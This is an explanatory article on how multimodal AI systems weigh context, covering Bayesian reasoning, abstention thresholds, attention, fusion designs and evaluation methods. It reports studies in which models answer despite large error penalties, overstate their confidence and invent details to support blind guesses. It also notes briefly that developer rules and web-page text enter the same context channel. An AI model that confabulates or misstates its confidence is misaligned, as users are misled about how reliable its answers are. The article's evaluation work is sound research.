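# How multimodal AI systems use context to make decisions, and how they fail

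## What is context, and when should it change a decision?

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound, text or sensor readings, and turns them into an answer or an action. Examples include a phone assistant that answers questions about a photograph, a household robot that follows spoken instructions, and a software agent that reads a screen and clicks on it. Most current systems are built around a language model, and one that also accepts images, and sometimes sound or video, is called a multimodal model. The model processes its input as tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, or a list of numbers that represents a patch of an image or a slice of sound.

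The output depends on the present input and on what training left in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. What the model learned in training is usually called prior knowledge, and it leads the model to expect certain things before it receives the present input, such as that bananas are yellow. The input and the prior knowledge stay largely separate while a system is in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that when a software agent acts and gets feedback, the feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its context window, the tokens it can process at one time. The feedback reaches the weights only if developers later train the model on records of these interactions.

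In decision-making, context is information, other than the thing being judged, that should affect the judgment or the action. Engineers often shorten "context window" to "context", which causes some confusion. A context window can be full of tokens irrelevant to the decision and still lack the fact that matters.

### What counts as context

This use of "context" comes from context-aware computing, a field that developed in the 1990s around devices such as handheld tour guides. Dey and Abowd's 1999 paper, *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, reviewed the definitions then in use. Some listed examples, such as location, time of day and people nearby, but gave no way to decide whether anything not listed was context. Others offered synonyms such as "environment". Dey and Abowd instead defined context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation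 of an entity". They used "entity" to mean any person, place or thing that matters to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application.

They tested the definition on someone who uses a spreadsheet to add up a list of weights. The user's location is context because a user in the United States gets the total in pounds and ounces, while a user in Canada gets it in kilograms. The presence of other people in the room is not context because it makes no difference to the task. This is stricter than the definition, since other people in the room do characterize the user's situation on any ordinary reading. The example excludes them because they should not change the result, which is why the working definition above includes the word "should".

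A few years later, Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at Irvine, objected to the whole approach in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*. He described the engineering view as treating context as a stable set of facts that a designer can list in advance and keep separate from the activity. He argued that relevance arises in the activity itself. Two people discussing a book may ignore their location until one remarks that the place is too public, and then the location becomes the subject of the conversation. The objection is strong for multimodal models, which receive requests that no designer foresaw. It does not remove the need for a standard, because we can still ask in any particular case whether a different fact would have made a different decision correct.

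For these systems it helps to sort context into six kinds.

- The surrounding scene. A small dark blob on a tablecloth is probably a plate or a phone. The same blob on a distant road is probably a car.
- Accompanying text. A photograph of a woman lying on the floor means one thing under the caption "yoga class" and another under "found her like this".
- The user. "How many of these can I take?", sent with a picture of a packet of painkillers, has one answer for an adult and another for a child.
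- The task and its rules. A jar of peanut butter is an ordinary purchase until the shopping is for a school that bans nuts.
- Earlier events. A pan looks the same whether it left the heat an hour ago or a minute ago.
- The setting in which the system runs. A command that deletes a folder does no harm in a practice copy of a company's files and a great deal in the live system.

The picture reliably shows only the first of these, so the rest must reach the system some other way. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which compares computer-using agents with robots, describes an agent as choosing each action based on the goal, the history of the interaction so far and a persistent memory. A fact cannot influence the action if it appears in none of those three and was not supplied by training.

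### How context should change a belief

Suppose someone asks a household robot to sweeten a guest's tea, and the robot finds an open, unlabelled bowl of white powder that is either sugar or laundry detergent. A camera image like this one is three times as likely if the bowl holds sugar as if it holds detergent, so the powder's look favours sugar 3 to 1.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the look with the room, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 9 to 1 means 90 percent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its negation does:

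odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The room determines the prior odds, which are then multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 3 from the bowl's appearance. Suppose nine in ten such bowls hold sugar in a kitchen, but only one in twenty do in a laundry room.

| What the robot has to go on | Odds of sugar before the look | Odds after the look | Probability of sugar |
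|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| Laundry room | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| No information about the room, even odds | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The pixels that show the powder are the same in every row. Physicians reason the same way about screening tests. The same positive result is more likely to mean that the patient has the disease where the disease is common than where it is rare.

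In *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency* (2001), Torralba built a vision program on this formula, using the scene to set the prior odds. The program summarised a whole photograph in 60 numbers, without picking out individual objects, and used only those numbers to predict whether people, furniture, vehicles or trees were present. When it had to answer yes or no, it was right on 81 percent of the test scenes. For each category, it made high-confidence predictions on at least half the pictures, and 95 percent of those were correct. The scene is therefore useful but fallible evidence of what a picture contains.

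The multiplication is valid only if the look of a given powder does not depend on the room. Torralba makes much the same simplification, as a convenient approximation, for an object whose class, size and pose the program has already specified. The condition fails if dim yellow light in the kitchen makes detergent look like sugar, and the robot would then need a ratio measured under that light. Each piece of context must also count only once. If the robot sees a stove and then reads "kitchen" on the door, the sign adds almost no new evidence. Multiplying by 9 again would give 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent, which the evidence does not support.

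### How the costs of error decide the action

To decide whether to serve, the robot needs to know the loss from each outcome as well as the 96.4 percent probability of sugar. Suppose the loss is 100 for serving detergent, 0 for serving sugar, and 1 for asking a person who knows the answer. In the kitchen, the chance of detergent is 1 in 28, so the expected loss from serving is 100/28, or about 3.6. That is more than the loss from asking, so the robot should ask. It should certainly ask in the laundry room, where the expected loss from serving is about 86. Serving without asking makes sense only when the chance of detergent is below 1 percent. For a substance that looks the same, this requires a room where the odds of sugar are better than 33 to 1 before the robot looks.

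The loss from a mistake also depends on context. If the powder is for a child's pretend shop, where nobody will eat it and a mix-up has a loss of 5, the expected loss from going ahead in the kitchen is about 0.18, so the robot should proceed without asking anyone. The task reverses the decision even though the probability of sugar is unchanged. Context can also change the probability without affecting the decision. The probability of sugar is more than 80 points lower in the laundry room than in the kitchen, but the right action for the guest's tea is the same in both rooms, so an observer who saw only the action could not tell whether the robot had taken the room into account.

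A question-answering system faces the same choice when it decides whether to answer or decline. It should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by how good or bad each outcome is, a rule that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces to a 1970 result by Chow. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns 0. If the probability of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average. This is at least zero, the score for declining, exactly when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed that tests state such a threshold in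 their instructions, so that a model has the information it needs to decide whether to answer.

Declining to answer usually has a downside, and *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for it. If the penalty on a given question is L for an error and C for needlessly declining, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With the robot's figures of L = 100 and C = 1, the threshold is 98 percent. This is slightly lower than the 99 percent derived above because the formula also gives a point for a correct answer, but the robot's probability of being right about the kitchen powder is still too low.

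### Four points of failure

The first place the decision in this example can go wrong is perception. The washing machine is in the camera image, but the system misses it or mistakes it for an oven. It then applies kitchen odds in a laundry room and calculates 96.4 percent when the correct figure is 13.6 percent. Torralba shows a case of this kind, in which the program misidentified the scene and therefore detected a car wrongly. If serving detergent has a cost of 100 units, the robot would still ask despite the error, so a high cost can keep a perception error from changing the decision. At a cost of 20, the robot would go ahead and serve, because it would calculate an expected cost of 0.7 when the true figure is about 17.

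A system can also identify the room correctly but give it the wrong weight. If it ignores the room, it reports 75 percent in every room. If it treats being in the kitchen as conclusive, it serves whatever is in the bowl, even if the contents look or smell unusual. The same problem arises when a caption and an image disagree and the system must decide how much to trust each.

Sometimes the input lacks the context needed for a decision, as when the robot receives a close-up of the bowl that shows none of the room. The robot should recognise that the answer depends on a missing fact, and turn the camera or ask. The error is to fill the gap from prior knowledge without indicating that it has done so. If most white powder in the training pictures was in kitchens, the system will report something close to the figure for a kitchen, and readers of its output won't know that it assumed one.

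In the last failure, the robot correctly arrives at 96.4 percent and has the costs available, but serves the powder anyway. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, for this failure on text-only questions. They raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost every question. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

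That suggests usable information went unused, but the models' low scores and inflated confidence complicate the result. Declining every question would have scored 0, which is better than all ten models did with or without the outside rule. The models also greatly overstated their confidence, and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average. Moon removed the problem of inflated confidence by showing a model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asking whether to answer or abstain. Twelve versions of small open models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means completely disregarding the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

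Other evidence suggests that at least one model does make partial use of its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 27B, a mid-sized open model, predicted when it abstained. The model also responded to an instructed confidence threshold, but a 1-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 of a point of threshold, when it should have offset a full point.

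Greater ability does not reliably close the gap. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 text questions, half of which called for a refusal, and assigned each question its own penalty for error. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, the most of any model, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini had the best score when the penalties were included, 0.82 out of 1 compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because it declined 92 percent of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62 percent. The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain because the models ran without extended reasoning and other language models estimated the penalties. The order of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with human rankings.

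*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports a related gap in models that process images and sound. When a question assumes something that the picture or recording contradicts, the models' internal activity shows signs of the mismatch, reliably for vision and more weakly for audio, but the models fail to act on it. Robots can also fail at a further step, when they must turn a correct understanding into physical action. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into movement, treats this as a separate problem from connecting vision to language.

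Real errors often combine these failures. A robot that sees only the bowl, assumes it is in a kitchen and serves without asking has overlooked both a gap in its information and the consequences of being wrong. A wider camera angle would fix only part of the problem. Test scores can hide which failures occurred. In *Robobench* (2025), a set of planning tasks for robots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.94 when the instruction stated the goal and 61.38 when the instruction only implied it, with the same images and the same correct answers. The 18.56-point drop could mean that the model missed the hint, gave it too little weight, or inferred the goal but planned badly.

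## How do images, sound and text become one representation?

A language model computes only with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so a photograph must be converted into vectors before it can affect an answer. The conversion takes several steps, and any of them can lose a detail that would have changed the decision. Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) describes one example, an open model with about 30 billion parameters that can run on one consumer graphics card.

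### From pixels to tokens

Suppose the household robot with the bowl of white powder sends Muse Glimmer the question "Is this sugar?" and a 448-by-448-pixel photograph with a washing machine at its edge. The software first cuts the photograph into 32 rows of 32 squares called patches, each 14 pixels on a side, for a total of 1,024.

The patches go to the encoder, a network that turns raw pixels into vectors. Muse Glimmer's encoder has about 1.8 billion parameters in 50 layers. Each layer mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of plain white enamel can encode that the enamel belongs to a washing machine. The model then merges every two-by-two block of vectors into one. This leaves 16 rows of 16, or 256 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. An adapter, a small network between the encoder and the language model, then converts each visual token into a vector of 6,656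 numbers, the length of every vector inside the language model.

The question needs fewer steps. The tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 202,048 entries, and the model looks up a vector of 6,656 numbers for each piece. Visual tokens have no such vocabulary. As *Sema* (2026) points out, most current multimodal models take in only text as discrete symbols, although people often assume they take in everything this way. Images and sound arrive as continuous vectors.

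The 256 vectors from the picture and the few from the question now form one sequence, which passes through the language model's 52 layers. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the sequence. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

The number of visual tokens limits how much of an image's detail reaches the model. If the letters on a detergent box are five pixels tall, a whole short word may fall inside one token. Muse Glimmer gives larger pictures more tokens, up to 4,096, enough for a square picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has to shrink to about half its width and height to fit. Gemma 3, an older family of open models from Google, compresses images more heavily. It cuts an 896 by 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token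 Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. Its successor, Gemma 4, offers a choice of limits from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

The encoder processes the picture first, without the question, so it produces the same 256 vectors whether the user asks about the powder or the wallpaper. Meta also froze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the model trained. If the encoder discards the slight difference in grain between sugar and detergent, the language model cannot recover it.

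### How a text token draws on the picture

Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer of Muse Glimmer has 32 attention heads, small units that work in parallel. A head assigns each token a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j that token i has access to, and the result determines how much of token j's value it passes on:

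weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

output for i = Σⱼ (weight of j for i) × vⱼ

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The query has d entries, where d is 128 in Muse Glimmer. The sum over m covers all the accessible tokens, so the weights add up to 1.

In a toy example, the last text token before the answer attends to only three image tokens, with d = 4. Each value has two numbers, the first standing for powder and the second for laundry equipment.

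| Image token | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| Bowl | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.24, 0.67). The model transforms it and adds it to the text token's vector, which now strongly indicates a laundry room. If the dot product for the washing machine were −2 instead of 4, its weight would fall to 0.09. The washing machine would still be in the sequence and correctly encoded, but it would have almost no effect on the answer.

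Irrelevant tokens can reduce the attention weight on relevant ones. With the original numbers and 50 more tokens that each score 0, the washing machine's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.12. Training can counteract this by raising the scores of relevant tokens, but only for the kinds of relevance that the training data contained. Distance can also limit attention, because most of Muse Glimmer's layers use a window of 2,048 tokens, while the others cover the whole sequence. (Meta's report gives the ratio of windowed to full-sequence layers as two to one in one place and three to one in another.) If the photograph arrived 5,000 tokens before the question, only the full-sequence layers can connect the two directly.

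Researchers often display attention weights as a heat map over the picture to show what a model relied on. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested whether the weights are a good guide to this in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025). They asked ten open models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, and none was newer than 2024. They analysed 200 photographs whose main object the model had named correctly.

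Cutting off one head at a time from the image revealed little. In 80 percent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated. So the researchers disabled many combinations of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicted the answer's score from which heads were still working. The regression's coefficients estimate how much each head contributes. In every model, the regression explained more than 77 percent of the variation on average.

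The heads that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers. Their contributions did not correlate significantly with the attention weight they gave to the image, and in the LLaVA models some early heads gave the image high weights but contributed little. The weights were a better guide to which individual image tokens mattered, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but many heavily weighted tokens did not matter. A heat map that highlights the washing machine is therefore weak evidence that the washing machine affected the answer.

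Kim and colleagues also found that most of the image information went to the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the start of the model's turn, and very little went to the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping only the flow to those final tokens preserved 97.7 percent of the score that the most important heads had produced. They conclude that the meaning of the question reaches these tokens first, and that some heads then bring in the matching image information. However, the task was easy, since the model only had to name one obvious object, and the study did not cover reasoning, wrong answers or pictures that contradict the text.

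### Four ways to join the inputs

Muse Glimmer's arrangement is one of several, and each can lose different information. The simplest is to run a separate system on each input and combine their final decisions, for example by averaging the probabilities. Each system is then easy to test, and easy to drop if its sensor fails, but this approach loses any information that depends on how the inputs relate to each other. Suppose the task is to decide whether a speaker is naming the animal in a picture, and cats and dogs are equally common in both the pictures and the recordings. The picture alone gives a 50 percent chance of a match, and so does the recording, so both systems output 50 percent every time and no rule for combining those two numbers can recover the answer.

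Some systems convert every input into text before passing it to a language model. This can lose information. A caption such as "a bowl of white powder on a counter" leaves out the washing machine in the picture, and a transcript of someone saying "fine" leaves out the tone. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents that combine the inputs directly generally outperform agents that convert them into language first.

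Connecting an encoder to a language model through an adapter, as in Muse Glimmer, avoids that bottleneck because the language model receives the picture's vectors instead of a description of the picture. Details can still be lost if the encoder discards them before the question arrives. This design also uses a lot of memory, since every visual token normally stays there for the rest of the conversation.

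Cross-attention requires less computation. The image's vectors stay outside the token sequence, and extra attention layers within the language model let text tokens draw on them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the same formula as above, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. The image vectors do not change from layer to layer, so the language model cannot refine them. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) studied a version in which a text token also has direct access only to the most recent image. Earlier images are kept only as a few summary tokens in the text, so a robot that photographed the washing machine first and the bowl second would answer using the image of the bowl and a summary of the first image.

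When Böhle and colleagues trained both designs the same way, cross-attention came within a few percent of inserted image tokens on most benchmarks. Older cross-attention models had lagged further behind, especially on documents and charts. In a simulation of live video captioning with a 2-billion-parameter language model, cross-attention used about a fifth as much memory as inserted tokens and processed almost six times as many frames per second.

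The remaining design trains one network on mixed tokens from the start, with no separate encoder. Google DeepMind built the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 this way. The larger Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder of 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion version multiplies the raw pixels of each 48 by 48 patch by a single matrix and passes the result to the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that this model's output depends strongly on the vectors at the image positions through layer 22 of 48, and concludes that the early and middle layers act as an encoder. Since those layers also process text, images and text compete for the same parameters.

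Researchers use the names for these designs inconsistently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for an encoder attached by a shallow adapter, "mid-fusion" for features injected into the middle layers and "early fusion" for a single shared token space. It calls both mid-fusion and early fusion "native". Mokaria and colleagues also use "late" for adapters, but use "early" for end-to-end multimodal models in general. Elsewhere "late fusion" often means combining final decisions, so a claim that "late fusion loses detail" could be about any of several designs. The labels can be hard to apply even within one scheme. An and colleagues list the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as native, although it has a frozen vision encoder.

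### Whether a separate encoder helps

Published models differ in data, size and training budget, so comparing them does not show which design is better. For *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026), Brown, Hoang and colleagues therefore trained every model from scratch on the same data sources and compared models that had used the same total computation, including any spent on training an encoder beforehand. The paper separates three things that an encoder usually provides: earlier training on images, parameters reserved for vision, and processing of the image before it is combined with the text.

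An encoder that started from random weights and learned together with the language model did as well as encoders that had already trained on the same images. Reserved parameters mattered much more than this earlier training, as the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model show. All rows except "No encoder" include an extra 0.4 billion parameters.

| Design | Visual questions (%) | Reading text and charts (%) | Language tests (%) |
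|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| No encoder, wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Vision-only parameters in the first 8 layers | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Vision-only parameters in the last 8 layers | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |

Removing the encoder lowered scores by 5.4 points on visual questions overall and by 13 points on reading text and charts. Reserving extra parameters for image tokens in the first eight layers recovered the overall loss, but using the same number of parameters to widen the shared network did not. Reserving them in the last eight layers lowered scores further. Vision therefore seems to need its own parameters in the early layers, but not necessarily a separate encoder. Across five sizes, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, models without an encoder needed about three times as much computation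 to match those with one.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about doing without encoders. They also found that encoder-free models trail at small scale, but they predict that the gap will close at around 10²² floating-point operations, a modest amount of compute for a commercial model. Brown and colleagues tested up to nearly three times that amount, and the encoder-free models still trailed. The two results are not directly comparable, because the groups used different data and different measures. Chen and colleagues based their forecast on training loss, while Brown and colleagues relied mainly on questions about pictures.

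Brown and colleagues also trained on small pictures, 224 pixels on a side. One of their encoder-free variants, with a more elaborate first step for the patches, matched the encoder when it compressed 640-pixel pictures into the same 256 tokens. Their encoders were trained only on the shared images, so publicly released encoders with much larger training sets could still help. For models of this size, the evidence favours reserving capacity for vision, particularly when the decision depends on small text. It does not settle the question for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their designs.

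### What training rewards

A model can have the right connections between picture and text and still make little use of them, because training determines how much it uses them. In standard training, the model predicts the next token and incurs a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Brown and colleagues counted this loss only on text tokens, as is common, so using the picture lowers the loss only when it helps the model predict the text.

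That improvement can be small. Suppose 95 percent of the captions about bananas in the training data call them yellow and 5 percent call them green. A model that gives ten colours equal probability has an average loss of 2.30 on the colour word. A model that ignores the picture but has learned the proportions has a loss of 0.20, and one that reads the colour perfectly from the picture has a loss of 0. Learning the proportions therefore provides 91 percent of the possible improvement. Using the picture provides the other 9 percent, about three quarters of it from green bananas. The picture helps even less with words such as "the" and "is".

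In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a large scale by training pairs of models on identical text. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding. Without the images, the loss on text that accompanied pictures was only about 3 percent higher at the smallest amount of training computation and 8 percent at the largest. The advantage from images grew by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in computation within the range tested. The largest model used 3 billion parameters per token, so how far the trend continues is unknown.

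The average of 3 to 8 percent combines many words that the text already predicts with a few that only the picture can supply. A decision may depend entirely on those few, so pictures can still be important. But because the average is so small, a model can achieve most of its reduction in loss while using pictures very little.

The order of training can make this worse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes "vision laziness", in which models that receive images only late in training keep relying on language priors, the expectations they learned from text. Brown and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Scores on visual questions fell clearly when they trained on text alone for the first 25 to 75 percent of the run, with the total number of image examples unchanged.

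Later training can reward something closer to the right behaviour. Muse Glimmer first learned to match the word probabilities of a larger Meta model, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. If success depends on the picture, the reward encourages the model to use it. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model used the picture or guessed well from the question, so the choice of tasks still matters.

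### Sound, video and everything else in the window

Sound enters in much the same way as images. Gemma 4 divides a recording into 40-millisecond pieces, each containing 640 numbers at 16,000 samples per second. The smallest models in the family pass the sound through an encoder of 305 million parameters. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes how the 12-billion-parameter model instead converts each piece directly into one token. This produces 25 tokens per second, or 1,500 per minute, and the tokens can carry tone of voice and background noise as well as words.

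At 256 tokens per frame and 25 frames per second, one minute of video would take 384,000 tokens, about three times the roughly 128,000 that Muse Glimmer accepted in the last stage of its initial training. Systems therefore drop frames. At one frame per second, a minute takes 15,360 tokens, but the frames may miss a hand that tips powder into a cup in half a second. *OmniEncoder* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps full visual detail for only two frames in each second and adds one motion token for each of the original 25. The method also places the sound for each moment next to that moment's visual tokens, which helps the model connect a crash with the object that fell.

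Retrieved documents, user profiles and conversation history usually enter as text. For a question about painkillers, a line in the user's profile may give their age as nine, and a document retrieved by a search program may give the correct dose. Both become tokens in the same sequence as the picture. Mokaria and colleagues describe several kinds of memory that supply this text, including databases that the model queries and short notes that an agent writes after one attempt and reuses in the next. Each adds a step that selects text before the model processes the sequence. If the search program returns the adult dose, or a summary of the conversation omits the user's age, even perfect attention to the remaining tokens will not correct the error.

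In the context window, a developer's rule, a user's request and a sentence on a web page all become vectors of the same kind, with no separate channel for text that has more authority. Special tokens mark where each begins, and training teaches the model to treat them differently, but nothing in the attention formula ensures that the rule outweighs the web page.

### From representation to movement

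A vision-language-action model, which controls a robot, builds the same kind of sequence from camera images, an instruction and often the current positions of the joints. It outputs movements, sometimes along with words. One common method represents movements as tokens. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, the designer can divide that range into 256 intervals of about 0.4 millimetres and assign a token to each. The model predicts one token for movement along each axis, one for each rotation and one for the opening of the gripper, as it would predict words. Software then converts the tokens back into distances and angles.

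Another method attaches a smaller network that uses the language model's internal vectors to generate a short series of continuous movements. This network often starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps. This avoids rounding and produces smoother motion, but the smaller network can use only the context it has learned to extract from those vectors.

With either method, training usually rewards movements that match recorded demonstrations. If every recording with a bowl and a teacup shows the robot sweetening the tea, the model can match the recordings without using the instruction, just as a captioning model can predict "yellow" without using the picture. Ignoring the instruction causes an error only when someone gives a different one in the same scene, such as "leave the bowl where it is". After each movement, the robot takes a new picture and repeats the process. If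 the first movement was a mistake, the next picture shows its result, perhaps with the powder already in the cup.

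## How can evaluators tell whether a system used the context?

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture, by relying on prior knowledge, the wording of the question, the list of options or luck. To find out whether it used the picture, evaluators have to change what the model receives and check whether its answer changes as it should.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, showed that training can raise a model's score on questions with pictures without teaching it to use the pictures. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on geometry questions. One version saw the real diagrams, and the other saw a plain grey canvas in place of each diagram. On new questions with real diagrams, the version trained with diagrams gained 23.8 points and the grey-canvas version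 gained 12.5, so about half the improvement required no diagrams in training. For a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the share of the improvement that required no diagrams was 78 percent.

In two longer runs with real diagrams, the geometry score rose from 17.5 percent to about 44 percent, but the score for locating a named point on a plot fell from 45.5 percent to about 41 percent. An evaluator who had only the geometry score would probably have concluded that the model had become better at reading diagrams.

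### Withholding the image

The simplest check is the blind baseline, the score a model gets when the evaluator withholds the image. Suppose a model scores 72 percent on a four-option test with the images and 60 percent without them. Guessing alone would give 25 percent, so the model is 47 points above chance with the images and 35 points above chance without them. Only 12 of the 47 points, about a quarter, needed the image. Ye and colleagues express this as the share of performance that survives:

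share kept without the image = (blind score − chance) ÷ (score with image − chance)

Here the share is 35/47, or 0.74. The uncorrected ratio, 60/72, is higher, at 0.83, because guessing inflates both scores. The correction can change the conclusion about a test. When Ye and colleagues examined the untrained 3B model, the uncorrected ratios were 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematical diagrams. After the correction, they were 0.27 and 0.66. The two BLINK ratios imply that the model scored only about 1.3 times chance even with the pictures, so most of its score without them came from guessing.

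The 12 points are a net figure. For example, the images might have helped on 20 questions in every hundred and misled the model on 8. The blind baseline measures how many questions a particular model can answer without the images, but the model may still have used the images on those questions when it had them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), restoring the images added between 16 and 45 points, depending on the model.

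A very low blind score is more informative. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 percent without them, while people scored 93.1 percent with them. Answers were free-form, so guesses were less likely to be correct. Astra passed only four questions blind on all three attempts. Most of its blind passes were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

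Many older tests do much worse on this check. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five lightweight models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks, without the images. The models averaged 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions. The researchers discarded 40.7 percent of the questions as too easy to answer without the images. After they filtered out questions with other faults, 27 models ranked almost the same on the remaining questions as on the full pool, with a correlation of 0.98. Questions that models can answer without the images may therefore do little harm to someone who only wants to pick the best model, but they mislead someone who wants to know whether a model can read pictures.

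How the image is withheld also affects the score. The untrained model in Ye and colleagues' study scored 9.0 percent on geometry with a grey canvas and 6.8 percent with no image at all. When a picture is missing, a model may say so or refuse to answer, so its score can reflect that reaction as well as the lost information. *MMPB* (2025), which tests whether models recognise people and things that a user has introduced to them, dealt with this by predicting the scores for blacked-out pictures. A model that relied on the text properly should score 0 percent on one kind of question, 100 percent on another and 50 percent on a third, and the six models tested came close to those values.

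Evaluators can also keep the picture and remove the question, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does in its test of Polish. If a model still picks the right option, the options themselves probably reveal the answer.

### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the two items in each pair differ in one piece of context, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For example, a model that calls everything unsafe scores 50 percent on a safety test with 50 safe items and 50 unsafe ones. If the evaluator arranges the same items in pairs, each with one request and two pictures, one that makes the request safe and one that makes it unsafe, the model gets one item wrong in every pair and scores 0 percent.

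Ye and colleagues built their pairs from plots of labelled points. In one pair, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot, that point is K8, at (−1, −1). The second plot is identical except that K8 is at (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer both times, so it cannot get both right.

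A model that answers at random, saying "unsafe" with probability p whatever the picture shows, passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. Pair scores also reflect how errors are spread across pairs, which ordinary accuracy does not. A model that is right on 80 percent of items makes 40 errors in 100 pairs. It passes 80 pairs if the errors come two to a pair, but only 60 if each falls in a different pair.

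Passing shows that something in the changed image affected the answer, but it might not be the fact the evaluator meant to test. If all the dangerous pictures are also darker, a model could pass by using brightness alone. Ye and colleagues checked that simple linear classifiers could not tell their paired images apart. They also included pairs in which the image changes but the correct answer does not, to catch models that respond to any change. Controlling what differs between images is easy with computer-drawn plots and much harder with photographs.

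In safety decisions, the danger often comes from the combination of a picture and a request. Evaluators can test whether a system recognises this by pairing each of two pictures with each of two requests. One picture shows a bowl of white powder next to a detergent box, and the other shows it next to a sugar packet. One request asks how much of the powder to put in the tea, and the other asks what colour the bowl is. The table gives danger ratings from 0 to 1 for three imaginary models.

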